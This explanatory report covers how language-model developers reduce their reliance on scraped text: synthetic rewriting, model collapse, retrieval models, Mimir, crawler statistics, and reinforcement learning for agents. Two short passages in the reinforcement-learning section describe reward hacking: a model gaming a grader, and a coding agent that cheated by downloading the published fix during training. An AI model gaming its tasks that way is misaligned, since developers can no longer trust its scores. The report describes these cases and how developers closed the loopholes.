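None of this physics is on the shop's page. The model would have to supply it from its own training, along with any errors.

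### How much synthetic text helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on mixtures of synthetic text and unfiltered Common Crawl pages totaling up to 200 billion tokens. They compared the models' loss on other text, such as books, research papers and Wikipedia.

| Synthetic share | Rewritten pages | Generated textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, in larger runs | Better than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens |
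| 67% | About as good as 33% | Worse than web pages alone |
| 100% | No faster than web pages alone | Much worse than web pages alone |

Rewritten text therefore has no sharp limit at which it becomes harmful, but it loses its advantage when it is the only training data. A finer search put the best share at about 30%, though this is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. For model-written textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. The comparison with unfiltered pages also favors rewriting, since ordinary filtering might have produced some of the same speed-up.

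*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports a similar gain at a larger size. DatologyAI trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 60% web pages and 40% rewritten text. After 23 billion tokens, it matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web pages, a 7.7-fold speed-up. But DatologyAI rewrote better pages than the ones the other model trained on, so the speed-up doesn't come from rewriting alone.

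A smaller test in the same paper separates the two effects. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion tokens of something else:

| The other 10 billion tokens | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same good text again | 45.5% |
| Ordinary web pages | 45.6% |
| Ordinary web pages, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The same good text, rewritten | 49.2% |
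| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Here, adding ordinary web pages gave almost no benefit compared with repeating the good ones, while rewriting the good ones added 3.7 points. This is evidence against the claim that training needs newly collected text, at least for a small model. But the model that did the rewriting had trained on far more than 10 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training.

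Qin and colleagues are much less optimistic about large models. They trained models on original text along with paraphrases of it, and measured how much fresh text the paraphrases were worth. By their formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrases would be worth about 35 times as much fresh text as the original corpus contains for a model with 30 million parameters, but only about 3% as much as the corpus contains for one with 7 billion. Above about 100 million parameters, plain repetition is worth more than paraphrasing.

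DatologyAI's results at 8 billion parameters don't directly contradict this, because its rewrites came from a different collection of pages and so added new information. Qin and colleagues extrapolated their figure for 7 billion parameters from much smaller models. They also used a small paraphrasing model, and their text was already heavily filtered, which left less to improve. Nobody has yet run their test on a large model, so it is uncertain how much a leading developer would gain from paraphrasing pages it already trains on.

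### What developers disclose

Rewriting is now common among developers whose models anyone can download. *BeyondWeb* lists the developers of Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5 among those reporting it, and *It's All Training* (2026) adds MiniMax and Nvidia, for recent models. The most detailed figures come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity's developers: about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up about 40%.

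Producing text on this scale takes fairly little computing power. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites from a 70-billion-parameter model were no better for training than rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter model. Reading and rewriting 6.5 trillion tokens with the smaller model would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

### Model collapse and the reply

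Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warn of what could happen if models keep training on one another's output. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions wormsnakes, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions wormsnakes is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

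If a model's sentences never mention wormsnakes and the next model trains only on those sentences, it can't learn about wormsnakes, and neither can any model after it. Rare subjects disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform over many generations. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. Real models also misjudge how often subjects appear in their training data, and these errors can build up in the same way.

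To test the idea, the team further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, rose from 20 to 28, so the loss rose by about 0.3. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor. Their method of generating text also favoured the most probable wording, which probably made rare content disappear faster.

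Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that developers don't throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it, both in experiments and in a simple mathematical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In the mathematical model, if c is the error after the first round, the error after n rounds is

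replacing: c × n

adding: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 rounds, the error is 100c if each new batch replaces the earlier data, but 1.63c if each batch is added to it. With addition, the error never exceeds 1.65c, however many rounds there are. The n-th batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the result by 1/n as much, and the error depends on the square of that shift.

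Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their loss rose when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. When the replacement dataset was made as large as the combined one, loss rose more slowly but still rose, so the original stories mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data rather than the value of human authorship.

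Synthetic data can do some harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much of it can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes adding new real data in every round as another remedy. But if keeping the original data is enough, developers can prevent collapse with the archives they already have.

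Phi-4 and Trinity were also trained under very different conditions from those that Shumailov and colleagues studied, since both used a great deal of text that models hadn't written. Kang and colleagues tested a single round of synthetic training. They found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but the poor results from generated textbooks resembled what the theory predicts.

### Seeds and generators

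Synthetic text reduces how much text a developer has to collect, but most of it still depends on earlier scraping. Each rewritten text needs a source document. Phi-4's developers found that even minor errors in a source document could badly damage the text made from it, so they needed sources that were accurate as well as plentiful. Generated textbooks need less source text, but the model that writes them learned its facts from its own training data.

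The French company Pleias came close to avoiding unlicensed seeds. *It's All Training* describes the company's SYNTH corpus, which has nearly 80 billion tokens and is based mainly on 58,698 openly licensed Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs, even after those two had received extra training in answering questions. Pleias's models did worse than comparable ones on tests of broad knowledge of the web, which the paper attributes to the limited range of seeds.

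To write SYNTH, however, Pleias adapted Google's Gemma 3, used Alibaba's Qwen3 for arithmetic, and trained its reasoning model on answers from a frontier model. Like MixtureVitae, SYNTH still depends on whatever those models learned from, even though its seeds are openly licensed.

Models also can't write reliably about events after their training unless someone gives them a source. Pleias added 130 documents to its seeds, partly to cover recent events and AI research that its copy of Wikipedia was too old to include.

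## RETRO and Mimir: models that look text up or reuse their layers

Phi-4 was weakest on obscure facts, but a model doesn't have to store a fact if it can look it up. In 2021 DeepMind tested this at large scale with RETRO, a small language model that searches a database of nearly two trillion tokens as it generates text. RETRO did about as well as models 25 times its size, but most of its database came from the web. Mimir, a Danish model from August 2026, instead runs each token through the same layers several times. Its developers trained it on far less text than usual and without a large web corpus, but it has less knowledge of the world.

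### Why models miss rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how many training documents mention it. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, the team counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were 10 matching documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents, the same kind of relationship that Udandarao and colleagues later found for images. The counts overstate the number of useful documents, since only a third of those the team checked contained enough information to answer the question.

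People who could read the relevant Wikipedia pages did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. The team also tested the effect of relevant documents directly. They deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

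Collecting more text is a slow way to fix this. On BLOOM's trend, five times as much text would add about 7 points. Adding different sources may not help much, because the facts that were rare in one corpus were mostly rare in the others. Larger models do better, but if the trend across the BLOOM models continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. That estimate is very uncertain because it extends the trend far beyond the models measured.

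Models did much better when they could look facts up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave them three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by an ordinary keyword search, accuracy on rare facts was no longer low. A single page was enough if the search found it, whereas a model relying on memory might need to train on thousands.

### How RETRO looks text up

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built the search into the model itself. It works in four steps:

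1. Software cuts the database into chunks of 64 tokens, about 48 words each. BERT, an older language model, turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and chunks on similar subjects get similar lists. The database stores the list, the chunk and the 64 tokens that came after it in the original document.
2. The software also cuts the text that RETRO is reading or writing into 64-token chunks. After each one, it finds the stored chunks with the most similar lists.
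3. A small additional network processes these neighbours together with their continuations.
4. RETRO uses the result while predicting the next 64 tokens.

If the current chunk is about pruning apple trees, a neighbour may come from another gardening site, and its continuation may give late winter as the best time to prune. RETRO uses attention to control how much each retrieved token contributes. Attention scores every token's relevance to the current position and converts the scores into weights, the same way CLIP turns similarities into probabilities.

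During training, the software filters out neighbours from the same document as the text RETRO is learning to predict, because their continuations could reveal that text. Searching the whole database takes about 10 milliseconds per chunk. BERT's parameters stay fixed, so DeepMind could also find the neighbours for all the training text in advance.

### RETRO against models 25 times larger

DeepMind compared a RETRO model of 7.5 billion parameters with Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion, and Gopher, which has 280 billion. RETRO predicted text better than either on most parts of the Pile. In comparisons with ordinary models trained by the same team, adding the database helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. It didn't help with mathematics problems or technical chat logs, probably because the search found nothing useful for them.

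Some of the improvement came from copying. On a set of Wikipedia articles, an ordinary model had a perplexity of 23.0. A RETRO model searching only Wikipedia reached 19.0, and with the full database it reached 3.9, partly because the database contained copies of test passages that DeepMind's filter had missed. RETRO still beat ordinary models of every size on a fairer test, which used articles written or heavily edited after DeepMind collected its data. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RETRO answered 45.5% correctly when it could use Wikipedia passages, while an ordinary model without retrieval answered 30.4%. Other retrieval systems of the time scored above 50%.

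RETRO's database makes it a weaker argument against scraping. The database held 1.75 trillion tokens, about 56% from web pages, 22% from computer code, 14% from news, 8% from books and less than 1% from Wikipedia. Borgeaud and colleagues also trained the model itself on text from the same sources. RETRO can therefore use scraped text with fewer parameters, but it still needs that text. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, a 2023 follow-up, doesn't show how much training text retrieval could save, because it compares ordinary and RETRO models trained on the same 330 billion tokens.

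### SILO's removable store

A developer could train a model on openly licensed text and keep everything else in an editable database. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SILO Language Models* with models of 1.3 billion parameters. For their main test, they trained a model on about 100 billion tokens of public-domain text and openly licensed software. Code made up 59% of this data and legal documents 27%, so it included very little news and few modern books.

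For each kind of text in the test, the team built a store of similar text that records every token along with a list of numbers describing the words before it. To predict a token, SILO finds the stored contexts most like the current one, looks up which tokens followed them, and averages this evidence with its own prediction.

Suppose that SILO gives "winter" a probability of 10% as the next word, and the store gives it 80%. If the store counts for 30% of the average, the result is

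0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%

and the loss on that word falls from 2.30 to 1.17.

Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a similar-sized model trained on the Pile. These are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Text | SILO alone | SILO with store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
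| Copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight kinds tested | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia. With it, SILO overtook Pythia on news and clinical notes but closed only 28% of the gap on books. On ten text classification tests, the store raised SILO's average score from 57.0% to 71.1%, slightly above Pythia's 70.8%.

The comparison favours SILO in two ways. Each of its stores held text of the same kind as the test, and Pythia had no store, though adding one improved Pythia too. Placing retrieved passages in front of the text for the model to read is closer to how chatbots use search results, but it closed only 27% of the gap.

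SILO's method would be hard to use with a web-sized database. By DeepMind's figures, a similar token-by-token store takes 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens in Wikipedia. At that rate, RETRO's full database would take about 6,700 terabytes. It takes only 93 terabytes because RETRO stores one list per chunk instead of one per token.

SILO gives owners a much more effective opt-out than robots.txt. Deleting a newspaper's articles from the store guarantees that they no longer affect any answer, whereas a developer can't reliably remove them from a trained model's parameters. But somebody still has to collect the articles first. Min and colleagues argue that being able to credit and remove sources would strengthen a fair-use defence. The Wikimedia Foundation's view of fetched pages implies, though, that this defence would be weaker for answers that reproduce stored text.

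### A lookup table inside the model

Some newer models look things up without storing any documents. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory table developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A language model normally uses several layers of calculation to recognise a name such as "Alexander the Great". With Engram, a simple formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers in a very large table. The model reads those rows and uses as much of their content as suits the context.

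The researchers compared two models with 27 billion parameters each and the same amount of computation per token. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token. The other replaced some of those parameters with Engram's table. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, as one might expect from a memory, but it gained more, 5.0 points, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues think the table spares the early layers routine work and leaves more of the network for reasoning. In smaller trials, models did best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that aren't used for every token, and worse when it got all of them.

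Such tables can be very large because they don't have to be stored in a chip's limited fast memory. Moving one with 100 billion parameters to ordinary computer memory slowed the model by less than 3%. But the table's contents come from training, so developers can't add yesterday's news to it as they could to RETRO's database. In the Chinchilla formula's terms, Engram makes it easier to add parameters but doesn't address a shortage of text.

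### How Mimir reuses its layers

Mimir's developers changed both the model's design and its training data. The design comes from *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents its own model as an "existence proof" that competitive performance doesn't require enormous computing power or internet-scale raw text. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 1.78 billion parameters.

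In an ordinary language model, each token passes through every layer once. Mimir has two groups of layers, L and H, and applies them in the order LLLHLLLH. Each group keeps its own working state, a list of numbers for every token. In each half of the sequence, the model makes these updates:

L state = L layers applied to (L state + H state), three times

H state = H layers applied to (H state + L state), once

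The H state starts as the input text, and the L state as numbers fixed during training. The L layers refine their result three times before the H layers use it. If the two groups are equally large, the model uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5.5 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Reusing layers saves memory but doesn't make the model faster than an ordinary one of the same effective depth.

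A user also can't simply add more rounds for a harder problem. The first version of Mimir solved 87% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with the normal schedule, but only 0.5% with a third LLLH round. Adding two extra L steps to each round did little harm.

### Less text, but more carefully prepared

Mimir's developers skipped ordinary pretraining and trained the model on instructions and answers from the start. The model reads the whole instruction at once, and the software calculates the loss only on the answer. The first version trained on a corpus of 70.5 billion tokens from 161 datasets, and the improved version, 1.5, continued training on a corpus of 103 billion. The number of training steps implies that the two stages together processed about 750 billion tokens, counting repeats, or about a tenth of the 7.7 trillion used for Ouro, another model that reuses its layers.

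| Model | Parameters | Average of seven English tests | MMLU | DROP | Maths and code average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimir 1.5 | 1.8 billion | 77.8 | 67.4 | 88.8 | 71.1 |
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 66.1 | 58.7 | 78.1 | 46.9 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 70.2 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 60.8 |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 61.6 | 62.1 | 52.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 77.1 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 85.8 |

These scores are remarkable for such a small model, but the English average makes it look stronger than it is. Mimir's narrow lead over Qwen 3.5 comes from DROP, which tests comprehension of a supplied passage. Without DROP, Qwen leads by 76.2 to 76.0. Two of the other English tests also supply the text, and none of the seven requires obscure facts. On MMLU, which does require knowledge, Mimir is 12 points behind. About 17% of the first version's training tokens came from collections of tasks built partly from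 existing benchmarks, so Mimir had trained on similar questions.

The paper doesn't separate the effect of reusing layers from the effect of the training data. Mimir 1.5 solved 73% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while HRM-Text, which has the same basic design, solved none. The training data probably explains most of that difference.

"Permissible" data also includes more than openly licensed text. Mimir's corpus contains material used by agreement with Danish publishers, and other text used under the European Union's text-mining exception for research institutions. For some datasets, the developers were unsure whether the owners had opted out. They used Google's Gemma 4 to write and check much of the synthetic material, so some of Mimir's ability, like that of Pleias's models, may come from text its developers never collected.

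Schneider-Kamp and colleagues warn that Mimir's "factual knowledge is limited", partly because of its size. They expect it to do worse than a model with ordinary web pretraining on subjects missing from its training mixture. Retrieval would be an obvious remedy, and Mimir has already learned to use software tools. But the published scores are for the model on its own, so they don't show how well it would do with a search engine.

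### Does looking things up reduce scraping?

Retrieval is a good substitute for retraining when facts change. According to Borgeaud and colleagues, updating a database is orders of magnitude cheaper than training a new model. A chatbot can also look up an event from this morning. This weakens the claim that training needs newly collected text.

A chatbot that looks up a page still has to get it, either from an index that a crawler built earlier or by fetching it while the user waits. Both methods count as scraping under the broad definition on the OECD's blog. Live fetching can also copy a page more often than training does, because a fetch may serve only one question, while one copy is enough to train a model for all its users.

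Cloudflare classifies AI crawling by whether its purpose is to collect training data, build a search index, or respond to a user's request. It also has a category for mixed-purpose crawlers such as Google's, which collects pages for both ordinary search and AI. The October figures below come from *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), and the earlier ones come from *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026). Both use Cloudflare's measurements.

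| Purpose of AI crawler requests | September 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37.5% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Mixed | 58.6% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Search | 1.4% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| User request | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Undeclared | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The combined share of search and user requests rose from 3.6% to 15.5% in 13 months. At OpenAI, it rose from 23% of crawler requests in February to 51% in October. Training's share has fallen since June but is still higher than it was a year earlier, so these figures give little sign that looking pages up has replaced collecting them for training.

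The exact shares are uncertain because Cloudflare has twice changed how it classifies past requests. TechnologyChecker found that these changes cut search's share for August 2026 from 16.5% to 8.4%. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post about mid-2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear described search crawling as a small and declining share of Cloudflare's crawler traffic, but the reclassified figures show that share rising every month from May to September.

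Shares also don't show whether the number of training requests is rising or falling. Digiday reports that TollBit, which tracks bots on publishers' sites, found that training crawls fell about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for answers rose about 33% and crawls for AI search indexes rose about 59%. According to figures from the security company HUMAN, reported by Fortune (2026), training crawlers make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, and that share is also shrinking. HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year.

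Many of the new requests fail. Excluding six countries with anomalous data, Elbeyoglu found that crawlers acting for a user received a normal page only 24.4% of the time in October, compared with 62.7% for training crawlers. Sites refused 34.9% of the user requests, and another 18.9% were for pages that didn't exist. Some of the refused requests may have come from impostors using a known crawler's name. Even so, a developer that fetches pages live depends on what site owners allow today, unlike one that trains on old archives.

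## DeepSeek-R1 and training agents by trial and error

Often a model can't look up the answer to a problem because nobody has published it, as with a bug in a company's own software, but a computer can still check whether an attempted fix works. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much a model could improve by repeatedly attempting checkable problems, without training on more text from the web. Developers have since used the same method to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools.

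### Learning from groups of attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek then created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this model, without first training it on examples of good answers.

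DeepSeek's problems for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and at least 17,000 coding problems. Software could check every answer by comparing it with a known one or by running the model's program on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided using another model to grade the reasoning problems, because a model trained for a long time may learn to get high scores from the grader without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

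These problems contain very little text. The mathematics questions average 122 tokens, so all 26,000 come to about 3.2 million, less than a millionth of the pretraining corpus. Most of the text in this stage comes from the model itself, which wrote 16 attempts at each question. The software gave each attempt a reward r, then compared it with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

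It adjusted the parameters to increase the average, over all the attempts, of

A × log(probability of the attempt)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and attempts with a negative A less probable. The full rule also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose a model tries four times to add up the first 20 odd numbers and gets the right answer, 400, only once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

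| Answer | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 380 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 420 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 210 | 0 | −0.58 |

If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the update gives the most weight to whichever kind of answer is rarer in the group. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

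DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The attempts also grew longer as the model began checking its work and trying other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

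The 62-point rise required no additional pretraining text, which is strong evidence that progress doesn't need newly collected pages, at least in mathematics. But the method depended on the pages DeepSeek already had. DeepSeek writes that they contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that this let the base model produce plausible attempts to select from during reinforcement learning. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

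DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and about 800,000 further training examples, of which about 600,000 were correct solutions written by an intermediate model. The extra training changed how the model answered much more than which facts it could recall. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to everyday requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, while its score on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, went from 30.3% to 30.1%.

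### Building a coding environment

An agent practises in an environment, which consists of files and software it can use, a task, and a way to score the result. DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had given it little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. Later developers put much more work into training agents. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives one of the most detailed descriptions of this training.

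One of its tasks concerns Matplotlib, a program library for drawing charts. Clearing one chart made hidden labels reappear on others that shared its axes, and the agent had to fix this. Developers usually build such a task in five steps:

1. Software collects a fix that a programmer once submitted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the bug report behind it.
2. The bug report becomes the task description. If it is missing or too vague, a model writes a new one without revealing the solution.
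3. Software restores the project to its state before the fix, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can reset after each attempt.
4. It runs two groups of tests. One group must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the other must pass both times, to catch damage to other features. Xiaomi repeated these runs eight times to find tests that gave inconsistent results.
5. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it submits a solution, which the tests then score.

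*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes mining millions of bug reports and fixes in this way. DeepSeek filtered them, used a model to install the software each project needed, and trained on the resulting 24,667 coding tasks.

Agents can cheat on these tasks because the real fix is often on the web. In the Matplotlib case, the agent downloaded a newer version of the library and read the published solution. Xiaomi responded by cutting off network access and deleting later versions of the code, along with leftover files that might reveal the fix. It then had another agent look for remaining loopholes and repeated the process until that agent found none.

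### Simulated services and their data

To train agents for office work or travel booking, developers often simulate the services the agents would use. DeepSeek had a model fill a database with travel information, some of it from the internet, and write tools for querying it. In one task, the agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and both restaurants must have at least four stars. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but a short program can check whether a given plan does.

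The same model wrote the checking program and a sample solution, then made the task harder in stages. DeepSeek kept a task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best commercial model 62%, so these invented tasks were hard enough to be useful.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about their environments and in whether they count tasks or simulated services. The figures below come from the two reports above, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) on an earlier Xiaomi model, *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), and *EnvSched* (2026), which lists several systems for generating environments.

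| Model or system | Environments and tasks disclosed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 problems to solve by writing code, and 4,417 tasks in 1,827 simulated environments |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | More than 100,000 coding tasks |
| Keye-VL-2.0 | More than 150 kinds of simulated service |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Thousands of simulated workplaces, plus coding, visual and security tasks |
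| EnvScaler | 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments |

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) explains why developers build so many environments. No single one can capture all the ways people use software tools, but a varied set can teach a model habits that carry over to new environments.

Much of this material still comes from scraping, though in far smaller amounts than pretraining needs. Coding tasks start from material on GitHub, and DeepSeek built its search tasks around obscure names in web corpora. Developers also have other sources. Xiaomi used programming requests from its own employees and bought data from vendors. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set of 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for the data company Surge AI. 1,000 of them involve changing real software projects,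 so even new tasks may use existing public code.

### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further and has the model invent its own coding problems. Suppose that it writes a program that reverses a list and removes the first item. Given the input [3, 1, 2], the program returns [1, 3]. The model can turn this into three kinds of problem:

- predict the output from the program and the input
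- find an input that gives a particular output
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs

Software runs each problem's program to confirm that it works, is safe and always gives the same result before adding the problem to the collection. The same model then tries to solve the problems, and its successes and failures guide further training. The collection grows without anyone writing or scraping more problems.

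The phrase "Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle describes only the reinforcement learning. The procedure begins with a pretrained model, which learned to write programs from other people's code. A computer can also supply the right answer only to questions that can be settled by running a program, which excludes questions such as where a poet was born.

### Does practice add new abilities?

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that a model has learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

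1 − (1 − p)^k

With invented figures for two problems, the comparison can come out like this:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 6% | 30% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

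Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but sometimes reduced the number they could reach. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve, but that requires a stronger model.

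DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's methods fit this account in one respect. An update needs at least one success to reinforce, and DeepSeek discarded invented tasks that its model never solved in 100 attempts, while Xiaomi discarded groups of attempts that all failed.

But for long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. Although the model can do every step, it will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would give it only a 0.4% chance of success. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate to 99% per step, it will complete the long task 61% of the time.

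A developer can use this by starting with easy problems and adding harder ones as the model begins to solve them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this order can take a model beyond what its base model could do. Yue and colleagues, who hadn't tested agents, suggest that longer training, better exploration or multi-step work with tools might overcome the limit. When they raised the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better, but the base model still overtook it.

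Reports on larger models describe gains that continue with more training and carry over to other tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 did well on tests with tools it had not practised on, and Xiaomi found that training MiMo-V2-Flash on coding tasks also improved its mathematics and general reasoning. The larger version of MiMo-V2.6 raised its score on a software-engineering test from 58.4% to 72.6% during reinforcement learning. These results show that the training helps beyond the practice problems, but they don't settle the dispute, because they measure success over one or a few attempts and don't show what the starting models could have solved given hundreds.

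The disagreement affects how much the pretraining corpus must contain, and so how much scraping is needed. If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining must leave a model at least occasionally able to do almost everything it will later do. The corpus may only need to teach simpler skills if their critics are right that practice can combine them. In either case, the model must start with enough skill to succeed occasionally, and so far developers have achieved that by pretraining on large collections of human text.

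### Why computing power keeps growing

Developers can use far more computing power for reinforcement learning without collecting more text. In each update, MiMo-V2.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. With 42 billion parameters in use, generating these tokens and training on them takes roughly 10²¹ operations per update, so about 300 updates take as many operations as training GPT-3 did.

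Running the sandboxes is also a large job. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that runs tens of thousands at once. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports that Kimi K3's developers used 51 million sandboxes for reinforcement learning.

Xiaomi put the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model at $2.6 million. Making the attempts took 43.8% of this, updating the model 43.5%, and grading 12.7%. DeepSeek reports that its reinforcement learning budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

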